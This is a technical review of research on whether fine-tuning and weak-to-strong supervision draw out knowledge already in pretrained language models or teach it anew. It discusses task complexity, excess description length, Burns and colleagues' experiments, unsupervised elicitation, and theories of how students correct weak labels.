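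Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate the other half of the definition, the length of the shortest program *without* the model, so they can't calculate how much information a model holds about any task. Their closest substitute is the network with random weights. The best GSM8K score for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 was 1.1% starting from random weights, compared with 67.6% starting from the pretrained weights.

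This comparison is useful, but it can't prove that every program without the model must be long, because a search can miss programs that exist. For instance, a program containing all of OLMo3-7B's pretrained weights would be about 110 billion bits long and could score 67.6%. The search from random weights found nothing remotely as good, even though it included retraining the entire network on maths examples. School maths and translation are very plausibly complex tasks, but someone would have to argue that a less familiar task is complex too.

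*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, so the examples alone can't explain the large model's success.

But the large model may just be better at learning from 29 examples, and may not have known how to reason this way beforehand. Task complexity doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the program is shorter whether the weights already contain a skill or only make it quick to learn. In this sense, a model can "hold information" about a task that it has never been able to do.

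### Do the replies answer the critics?

Raghavendra and colleagues object that accuracy keeps rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes the target score. Some tasks may need an arbitrarily large amount of information to reach very high scores, yet very little to reach a respectable one. They found this in their own results, where even their largest programs could not raise OLMo3-32B's score on GSM8K much beyond 78.4%.

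This is a fair reply to the critics' stronger wording, in which a few examples should "saturate" performance. The critics' rising curve counted against the small-data claim, but it supports the hypothesis when the data is measured in bits. The maths training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used has 395,000 examples and compresses to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per example. Even at ten times that many bits per example, the 7,500 examples in the GSM8K experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues would fit in less than a megabyte, while Llama-3 8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes.

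This changes the question. The critics wanted to know whether the later examples improve a model's reasoning, and the fact that those examples take up less than a megabyte doesn't settle that. The new definition is also harder to refute than the old one. It doesn't fix the meaning of "short" or "high", so almost any curve that rises early will fit it, and because it is about "many" tasks, failure on any particular task need not refute it. The reply also leaves out the evidence from Facts100 that fine-tuning can add new facts.

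The other reply is to Chen, Perin and colleagues, who had retrained only the output layer and recovered just part of the gain on GSM8K. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same kind of training on OLMo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and scored far below the best that other methods achieved at the same length. They also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear change to the last layer can extract.

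This reply works better. The output layer has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so retraining it adds a lot of information where it does little good. Shorter programs did better by other means, so failure at the output layer is poor evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. That failure still counts against the style claim, because even a small change deep in the network could alter more than the choice of words.

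### What post-training changes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their measurements on post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and OLMo3-7B. The best GSM8K score for SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%. Program length changed more. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million for its best IFEval score. After post-training, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved any of the scores.

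The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model's 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program seems to have been a complete retrained copy of the model. Its size is a very loose upper bound on the program length needed for that score, because the copy came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the training should produce the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter.

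Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this argument elsewhere in their paper. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter and concluded that fine-tuning adds little information. At that rate, the changes to SmolLM3 would take 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed maths dataset, so storing the changes is a wasteful way to describe them. The drop from gigabytes to about a kilobyte after post-training therefore partly results from how Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote the longest program. The drop for OLMo3-7B, from millions of bits to thousands, is more believable.

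They interpret the drop as post-training bringing out what a model learned in pretraining. However, post-training would shorten the programs even if it had taught the task from scratch, because the information would then be in the weights, which don't count toward a program's length. Only the results for the pretrained models can show what pretraining supplied. SmolLM3's results fit the hypothesis somewhat poorly, since no program they tried brought the pretrained model within 24 points of the post-trained model's score on GSM8K.

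That gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. To isolate this, they also ran the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference between sentences, but the figures above come from the affected benchmarks. Second, the pretrained checkpoint comes from the end of SmolLM3's first training stage, after 8 trillion tokens. The model trained on another 3.2 trillion before the usual fine-tuning began, so some of the 24 points may come from that extra training.

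In a summary for the conference, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that their result supports the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information." Their short programs show that adapting a model to one task *can* take very little information. But the experiments don't measure how much SmolLM3 absorbed from the roughly 150 gigabytes of post-training data its developers used to prepare it for many tasks.

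### Counting only the bits that generalise

The length of a program includes everything in it, useful or not. If someone trains a model on 1,000 answers decided by coin tosses, storing them takes about 1,000 bits, although they contain nothing worth learning. This matters for weak labels, since their errors take up bits too. Donoway and colleagues have a measure that subtracts this waste, which they call excess description length (EDL):

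EDL = (bits to store the training labels) − n × (bits per new label after training)

Here n is the number of training examples. The number of bits needed to store each label depends on how well the model predicts it just before training on it, much as in the compressed-data programs. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 700 bits to store, and each new label would take half a bit with the trained model. The EDL is then 700 − 500 = 200 bits. For the coin tosses it is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, because the trained model predicts new tosses no better than before.

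Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching by how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In elicitation it falls from the start, because the first few examples identify which existing ability the task needs and later ones add little. In teaching it can rise for a while, for example when a task depends on many separate concepts. A model can't generalise well on such a task until it has met most of them, so the examples that supply the last concepts it needs add more than the early ones.

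A model that needs teaching may also have to learn a format, and it usually learns the format first. EDL per example can then fall early on and look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

The best evidence in *Bits That Count* comes from an experiment that controlled what the model already knew. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand changed the pattern on a later task from teaching to elicitation, and cut the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. The paper reports that the patterns held across several model families and in tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. This goes further than task complexity, a single number that doesn't distinguish a skill the model already had from one it learned quickly.

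However, EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same. The analysis also covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Simple tasks are another problem. A model might learn the seven-letter cipher from a single well-chosen example, and its EDL per example would then presumably fall from the start, even though the cipher was invented after pretraining ended.

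## The case that weak labels draw out what the strong model knows

Burns and colleagues had no measure like EDL in 2023, so their evidence for elicitation is indirect. If a student already knows how to do a task, a training method that gives weight to the student's own answers should help it, and other methods, such as prompting, should also draw out the knowledge. Larger students, which know more, should also depend less on their supervisors. The experiments support much of this for language tasks, but the results are mixed for chess and poor for predicting people's preferences.

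### Language, chess and human preferences

The largest base model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. For the language tasks, the team turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%. They trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and had it label the other half. The labels were probabilities, so they also showed how sure the supervisor was.

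Students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size fits the elicitation reading, because a larger model has learned more in pretraining and should need less help. It doesn't prove that reading, since larger models may also be better at learning from faulty labels.

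The gain for the largest student with the smallest supervisor is a little unclear. Burns and colleagues write in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the performance gap when it learns from a GPT-2-level model, but in their results the median recovery for this pairing is about 25%.

In the chess experiments, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, and the student trained on the supervisor's answers to another 50,000. PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, and larger base models solved more puzzles without any fine-tuning. The students that knew more chess therefore recovered a smaller share of the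 performance gap, which fits poorly with the elicitation reading.

Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning. PGR can hide this because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the model before fine-tuning. Suppose a base model solves 50% of puzzles, its supervisor solves 20%, and the strong ceiling is 80%. If the student solves 40% after training on the weak labels, its PGR is 0.33, even though the training lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points.

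*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* argues that a gain should count only if the student also beats the strong model without weak supervision. This seems right if the question is whether weak labels are useful. The paper also criticizes Burns and colleagues for never making this comparison. That criticism is unfair, because Burns and colleagues make the comparison for chess and plot the untuned models' scores on seven of the language tasks.

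Bootstrapping helped with chess. In this method, the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. With two models in between, accuracy kept rising with the student's size, whereas it had levelled off without bootstrapping. The process used no correct answers after the first supervisor's training, so that supervisor's labels must have contained more useful information than a large student could extract in one step. But bootstrapping barely helped on language tasks and did nothing for human preferences.

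Another chess experiment tested whether a student can go beyond what its supervisor understands. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on *correct* answers to easy puzzles. These models did better than untuned ones on average, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse. If the models had latent skill at hard puzzles, correct answers to easy ones didn't bring it out. Results were better in a similar experiment with language tasks, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

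The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred, using the data OpenAI trained its reward models on. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most disappointing result in the paper because the task is the closest of the three to how companies align models.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the comparison may not be "salient" to a base model, meaning that the model doesn't readily represent it. They tried to make it more salient by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, good and bad, without the human ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Since this step included no ratings, the student must have become better at using the weak labels it got afterwards. This gives the elicitation reading some support,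 although the student may also have learned something new about what good conversations are like.

### Training the student to trust itself

To stop the student from copying its supervisor's errors, Burns and colleagues tried to push it back towards what it "already internally knows". They added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

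Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w is the supervisor's probability, and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction for being far from its target. The weight α controls how much the student's own opinion counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single blended target:

target = (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂

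Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.4. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.7. With a rounding threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the target is then 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.18, so training pushes the student further towards "no", against its supervisor's label.

α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore dominate while the student is learning the task, and its own predictions count for more later. This fits the elicitation reading well because the extra term contains no outside information about any answer, so it can help only if the student's confident answers are better than the weak labels.

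At the largest gap between student and supervisor, this auxiliary confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole performance gap. The loss made smaller students slightly worse, which makes sense if they had less knowledge to draw on. It also helped little or did some harm on a few datasets, such as those where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

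The method does use one piece of outside information, the correct overall share of yes answers. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding threshold to make exactly half of each batch round to yes. This made little difference in most settings but mattered a good deal in a few.

A more serious reservation is that the confidence loss closely resembles older methods for handling noisy labels, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Its success shows that the student's predictions had become better than its supervisor's by the time α was high, but not whether those predictions came from pretraining or from a rule the student learned from the weak labels early in training and then refined.

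If the strong model already has the knowledge, a small change should bring it out, and limiting the change should make the supervisor's errors harder to learn. But when Burns and colleagues restricted the student's training with LoRA, they saw no improvement at any adapter size they tried, and stronger penalties on the weights didn't help much either. Morris and colleagues later found that training just 13 parameters could greatly improve a model's mathematics. The trials by Burns and colleagues were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they count only slightly against the elicitation reading.

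### Looking for the knowledge by other routes

Unless someone measures salience separately from PGR, it could explain any result, since a high PGR could mean that the task was salient and a low one that it wasn't. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience as an open problem, but they tried two measures of it.

The simpler measure was how well base models did on seven language tasks with no training, given only a prompt with five correctly answered examples. Small models did badly, but on many tasks the largest ones did about as well as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples can hardly teach a model to judge whether an excuse is reasonable, so the largest models must already have had most of what they needed. Lin and colleagues made the same argument with URIAL.

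When the five examples had weak labels, the models did worse than with correct ones, but the largest students did at least as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still usually better. These results support the elicitation reading for large models on familiar language tasks, but they also make the original finding less striking, since a short prompt could achieve much of the same gain.

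For the second measure, they trained linear probes on the activations in the model's last layer. Averaged over several language tasks, the results were:

| What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, correct labels | 72% |
| Whole model on weak labels, then a probe on correct labels | 78% |
| Whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Training on the faulty labels made the *correct* answers easier to read from the student's activations, closing 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. After the same weak-label training, the probe was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the activations contained better information than those answers showed.

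But the probe doesn't show whether the weak labels drew out this information or helped to create it. A linear probe detects only what the last layer represents linearly, so the base model may already have held the knowledge behind the extra six points in a form the probe couldn't read.

Burns and colleagues removed some of this doubt with a related experiment, in which they froze both the supervisor and the student and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. The results followed a similar pattern to those from full fine-tuning. A frozen student can't learn new features, so its advantage over its supervisor must depend on features it acquired in pretraining. The classifier still had to learn from the weak labels how to combine them.

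All these language results have a problem that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. The models' pretraining text may have included many of the tasks, at least indirectly, for example in questions on online forums. A future model that surpasses people may have abilities that no human text demonstrates, and these may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results could be too optimistic. They expect leakage to inflate prompting results more than fine-tuning results, because a prompt may work best when the model was pretrained on similar text.

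To rule out leakage, they ran a test with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. They froze the DINO networks and trained linear classifiers on top of them, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
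| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The students could not have seen the answers in pretraining, yet they still recovered about half the gap. This changes what "elicit" can mean, because DINO pretraining includes no category names and AlexNet's labels had to supply them. Pretraining had presumably arranged the images so that similar objects were easy to group, and the weak labels attached names to the groups. The result is good evidence that a student can gain without having stored the answers, but poor evidence that it "already knew" them in any ordinary sense.

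Weak labels may also fail to draw out what the strong model knows. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in each question, as a remark from someone asking for the student's opinion, which made the labels trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The pretrained models knew as much as before, so the drop must have come from how easy the labels were to copy. Stored knowledge is therefore not enough for large gains, even if it is necessary.

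### Elicitation without a supervisor

If weak labels only point to knowledge that a model already has, they might be unnecessary. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to get a base model to label its own training data. Their coauthors included Collin Burns and Jan Leike, who had also worked on the weak-to-strong experiments.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It scores each possible set D as follows:

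U(D) = w · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The first term, weighted by w, adds up how easily the model can predict each label yᵢ for a question xᵢ after seeing the rest of the set. The second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. Without it, the search can settle on giving every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

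There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so Wen and colleagues search step by step.

1. They give random labels to about eight examples.
2. They pick another example, give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others, and fix any contradictions this causes.
3. They keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score is lower, they sometimes keep it anyway, but less often as the search goes on.
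4. When the search ends, they fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

They compared this with fine-tuning on correct labels and on labels from GPT-4o, a stronger chat model. The models were Llama 3 base models.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
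| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5%* | 65.2% |

*For Alpaca, these are labels from one human rater per pair, and the test answers are the majority view of four.

Without any examples, the base models scored only 48% to 60% on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. People are bad at the blog task. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test posts, and the model reached nearly 80% without their help.

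This is the strongest evidence so far for the elicitation reading. The labels came from the model, whose weights stayed fixed during the search, so they can't have contained facts the model lacked. The result also makes the strong ceiling less ambiguous. Self-made labels came within about a point of the ceiling on TruthfulQA, so new learning from correct labels need not account for much of the ceiling there.

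Wen and colleagues also considered whether the models were just good at ignoring label errors. To test this, they added random errors to a set of correct labels until its accuracy matched that of the ICM labels. When they used each set in a prompt, the ICM labels worked substantially better every time. They suspect that the ICM labels matched the model's own understanding of the task, including its mistakes. This suggests that the usefulness of labels depends on how clearly they point to one concept, as well as on how many are right. But prompts hold relatively few examples (160 for Alpaca), and random errors might matter less in a larger training set.

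*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and treats the pretrained model as a prior, an initial estimate of how plausible each behaviour is. The most coherent set of answers is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe using the model, much as Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a model to compress training examples. This explains why a better pretrained model should give better labels, but the method is limited because the answers with the simplest description under the model need not be the ones the user wanted.

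Wen and colleagues built a task to show this. They pretended to like poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than chance at predicting which poem they would prefer. The model could obviously recognise the word, but nothing indicated that the word mattered. Even a rough set of labels could have indicated it. The failure shows that the ability to do a task is separate from the choice of which task to do, and a supervisor might provide either. On the elicitation reading, weak labels need to provide only the choice.

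ICM was also less successful on mathematics and coding. The team trained two reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model, one on ICM labels for 5,000 pairs of responses and the other on high-quality human labels, and used each to train an assistant. Another reward model gave the two assistants about the same average score. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and code.

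Tests of the reward models were less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 pairs, human labels gave Claude 4 Sonnet's reward model higher average accuracy than ICM did. On two difficult test sets, one of them mathematical, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues think this is unsurprising, since ICM can't go beyond a model's latent abilities. That may be right, but the human labels could also have brought out a latent ability that ICM did not. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than human labels.

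GSM8K and TruthfulQA may still be contaminated, since both are public and date from 2021. Wen and colleagues respond that they changed the format of the questions and that the untuned models scored close to chance. The low scores are weak evidence against contamination, because a base model can do badly on questions whose answers it has memorised if the prompt doesn't make the task clear to it. The Claude experiment is better protected because its training data was not in the pretraining text, but it is also where ICM had its clearest failures.

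### Two theories that start from stored knowledge

The two theoretical accounts below try to explain how weak labels could elicit knowledge from a strong model. Both assume that pretraining has stored the relevant knowledge. They can show that stored knowledge is enough for weak supervision to work in a simplified setting, but not that it caused the gains Burns and colleagues measured.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* describes the strong model as containing several latent concepts, such as different personas, and choosing among them with certain probabilities. The weak supervisor uses the right concept, but badly. In one example, a small supervisor is used to teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in a certain film, the supervisor answers like a pirate but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. GPT-3.5 should learn the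 persona from the supervisor and keep its own facts.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers can't do this perfectly. In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear rule, and the student's error has a lower limit that more data doesn't remove:

error ≥ [1/(1 + η)]² · E_weak + [η/(1 + η)]² · E_strong

E_weak and E_strong are the squared biases of the supervisor and the original strong model, and η measures how firmly training holds the student to its starting point. If η is 0, the student's error is at least as large as the supervisor's bias. If η is 1 and the two biases are equal, this minimum is half as large. So the theory allows the partial gains that Burns and colleagues found but rules out a complete recovery by this method.

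The researchers propose letting the strong model rewrite the labels. They put some of the supervisor's answers in a prompt, ask the untuned strong model to answer each training question in light of them, and then fine-tune it on the new answers. In the theory, the chance that the strong model picks the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer, even though the examples contain errors. With the pirate examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the right actor in the right voice.

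The experiments show how delicate the balance is. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on pirate-style answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and had GPT-4o score the results out of 10.

| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Labels rewritten by the strong model | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 |

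The researchers couldn't change the loss in OpenAI's models, so their stand-in trained the student on its own answers as well as its supervisor's. This preserved the student's factual knowledge but barely taught it the persona. Relying on the student's own answers apparently has drawbacks when the supervisor is right and the student's habits should change. All the strong models here had already been through post-training, so the results are better evidence about existing assistants than about what models learn in pretraining.

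In a follow-up to this work, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about rewriting labels. In a more general version of the theory, rewriting also leaves an error that more data can't remove. The strong model treats the supervisor's examples as good ones, so it can misjudge which concept they came from. Somerstep and colleagues describe another procedure that does reach the right answer in the limit, by combining the weak labels with samples from the strong model and correcting for the supervisor's distortions. They admit that it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematics. So the strong model's knowledge is sufficient in principle, but existing methods don't extract all of it.

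Awano and Suzuki make a weaker assumption about what the student knows. In their two-layer network, an input is a list of d numbers, and the correct reward for it is a sum of contributions from several tasks. Each contribution depends on the input only through one direction:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

In Awano and Suzuki's setup, a network must find a task's direction θ to do the task. Pretraining has narrowed the target task's direction to an s-dimensional subspace, and a supervisor that specialises in that task scores inputs for the student. They prove that many of the student's neurons align closely with the right direction after about s^(3/2) training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

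With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is around 1,000 steps. A learner without the subspace, using the standard method, needs about d^(p−1) examples, where p measures how well hidden the direction is. For p = 4, that is a trillion examples. These estimates leave out constants, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference is enormous.

Some of this speed comes from the set-up. The student generates its own inputs, and nearly all of them lie in the right subspace, whereas Burns and colleagues gave the student a fixed set of questions. The supervisor's scores are also mathematically transformed before they reach the student, and the proof requires the target reward to be the same for an input and its mirror image.

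Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps its other skills if it devotes enough neurons to them. In their comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on correct rewards damages skills whose directions resemble the target's. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weak supervision, because it changes the inputs as well as the labels. Ordinary fine-tuning gets inputs from the whole space, and those inputs may explain the damage more than the source of the labels does.

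The theorem also doesn't explain a high PGR, because the student's error in finding the target direction can't fall below a level set partly by the supervisor's errors. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can learn the target skill from its supervisor efficiently and without losing its other skills, but not that it will do the target task better than the supervisor.

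## The case that gains come from smoothing over label errors

A student can also beat its supervisor by smoothing over irregular errors in the labels, even if it knew nothing about the task beforehand. Several theories describe when this happens, and none assumes the student already knows the answers.

### Why errors can cancel out

Suppose a supervisor labels photographs of birds as herons or storks, and each label has a 70% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The student doesn't know what either bird is called, but it represents 101 photographs of herons so similarly that it has to give them all the same label. Training pushes it towards the label the supervisor gave most of them.

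The student is then wrong only if at least 51 of the 101 labels are wrong. The chance of this is

P(at least 51 wrong) = Σ C(101, k) · 0.3^k · 0.7^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101

The chance that the majority label is wrong among 101 similar photographs is about 0.000013, or 1 in 77,000. The supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student almost always, so with a strong ceiling of 100%, PGR is almost 1. With only five similar photographs, the majority label would be wrong 16% of the time, and the student's accuracy would fall to about 84%.

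The gain also depends on how the supervisor makes its mistakes. Suppose there are many groups of 101 similar photographs, and the student gives each group its most common label. The labels can be 70% accurate overall in very different ways:

| How the supervisor makes mistakes | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Each label has a 30% chance of being wrong | 70% | almost 100% |
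| All labels are right in 70% of the groups and wrong in the rest | 70% | 70% |
| All labels are right in half of the groups, and each label in the other half has a 60% chance of being wrong | 70% | about 51% |

Smoothing doesn't help when the supervisor mislabels whole groups of examples, because the student sees no correct labels in those groups and copies the mistakes. It makes things worse when the supervisor is wrong slightly more often than not in some groups, because the student discards the correct labels in nearly all of those groups.

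### Correcting labels from similar inputs

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a trained supervisor's errors are a fixed function of the input, so the usual theories of random label noise don't describe them. Their own theory depends on which inputs are neighbours, which for text might be paraphrases of each other. They apply the argument to one class of inputs at a time, such as negative film reviews.

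1. The supervisor labels some of the inputs wrongly, but many of these have correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call this property expansion.
2. The student is robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbours the same label.
3. If the student gets the correctly labelled inputs right, it will therefore get many of their wrongly labelled neighbours right too. To copy the supervisor's mistakes, it would have to make new mistakes on the correctly labelled inputs, and it would then fit the weak labels less well.

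For a student that always gives neighbours the same label, their inequality is

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here d is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels, α is the supervisor's error rate and c measures expansion. If c is 0.6, a set containing half of the correctly labelled inputs must neighbour more than 30% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem requires this only of sets that are large enough and that some possible student would label correctly. The full inequality adds a penalty for inputs on which the student isn't robust, and it applies only if d is not too large.

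Suppose the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the student disagrees with 10% of its labels, and c is 0.6. The student's error is then at most 12%. If c is 0, the limit rises to 30%, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. c is 0 for the supervisor that gets whole groups of photographs wrong, because those photographs have no correctly labelled neighbours.

The theory also extends to inputs that the supervisor left unlabelled, if they have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled inputs. In the ideal case, with c equal to 1 and a fully robust student,

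student's error on unlabelled inputs ≤ (d − α) / (1 − 2α)

If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time and the student disagrees with 26% of the supervisor's labels, the student is wrong on at most 10% of the unlabelled inputs.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a very crude supervisor. It labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. These are its worst results from five training runs:

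| Class of review | Supervisor's error | Student's error on labelled reviews | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

They estimated c at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. From these, they calculated that the student's error on labelled reviews should be at most 5% for the negative class and 37% for the positive class. The theory therefore guaranteed an improvement only for negative reviews, which is where the student improved. The theory fits this result well, but they tested only one rule on one dataset. They also had to estimate c with a heuristic that may miss the worst case, so the true limits could be higher.

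### The student's misfit with its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's gain to how badly it fits the weak labels. They study models that predict a number and measure errors as average squared differences. Their main result is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The proof is geometric.

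1. Treat every function that the student could learn as a point in a space, and assume that these points form a convex set, so that a blend of any two is also in the set. This holds if fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer.
2. Assume that the correct function is in the set. The supervisor's function may lie outside it.
3. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point in the set that is closest to the supervisor.
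4. From that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the correct function must be at least 90 degrees apart. Otherwise, a small step towards the correct function would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, and the student wouldn't be at the closest point.
5. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality.

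The bird photographs are a simple case. Let the correct value for all 101 herons be 1, and suppose the supervisor gives 1 to 70% of them and 0 to the rest. Its squared error is 0.30. A student that must give every photograph the same number will give the average, 0.7. Its misfit is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and its own error is 0.09, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor had given 0 to every photograph, the student would have too, and there would have been no misfit and no gain.

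Misfit is attractive as a measure because it requires no correct labels. In experiments with artificial data and with predictions of molecules' physical properties, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain was close to its misfit. But in one dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the best student had an error of 1.07, above the 0.90 obtained by subtracting misfit from the supervisor's error. The simple inequality failed there, presumably because the student couldn't represent the correct function exactly or had too little data. A more general version of the theorem allows for both.

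A large misfit can also mean that the student is bad at the task. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the supervisor had the better representation of the data, the misfit matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. They got the same reversal without the swap by cutting the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The larger student then learned a worse representation than its smaller supervisor, and training on the supervisor's labels left it less accurate than the supervisor. Misfit therefore predicts a gain only if pretraining has given the student features that fit the task.

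The original theorem doesn't cover classification, which most of the language experiments by Burns and colleagues involved. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to classification with cross-entropy. They also relax the assumption of a convex set by considering blends of k strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

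### Learning the pattern before the errors

Charikar and colleagues' inequality does not guarantee any gain for a student that can copy its supervisor perfectly, because that student's misfit would be zero after full training. A large language model may be such a student when all its parameters are trained. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, simple training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. On this view, the student beats its supervisor because training ends before the student has learned all the supervisor's errors.

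In a network with fixed features, it's easy to see why the timing matters. Suppose gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of reducing a model's error, trains the output layer to minimise squared error. One can split the supervisor's predictions into components that the network learns separately. After t steps, the network has learned the following share of each component:

share learned = 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

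Here η is the size of each step and λ measures how strongly the network's features respond to that component. Suppose ηλ is 0.1 for the correct pattern and 0.001 for the supervisor's errors. After 50 steps, the student has learned 99.5% of the pattern and only about 5% of the errors. After 5,000 steps, it has learned more than 99% of both, so it repeats nearly all of its supervisor's mistakes.

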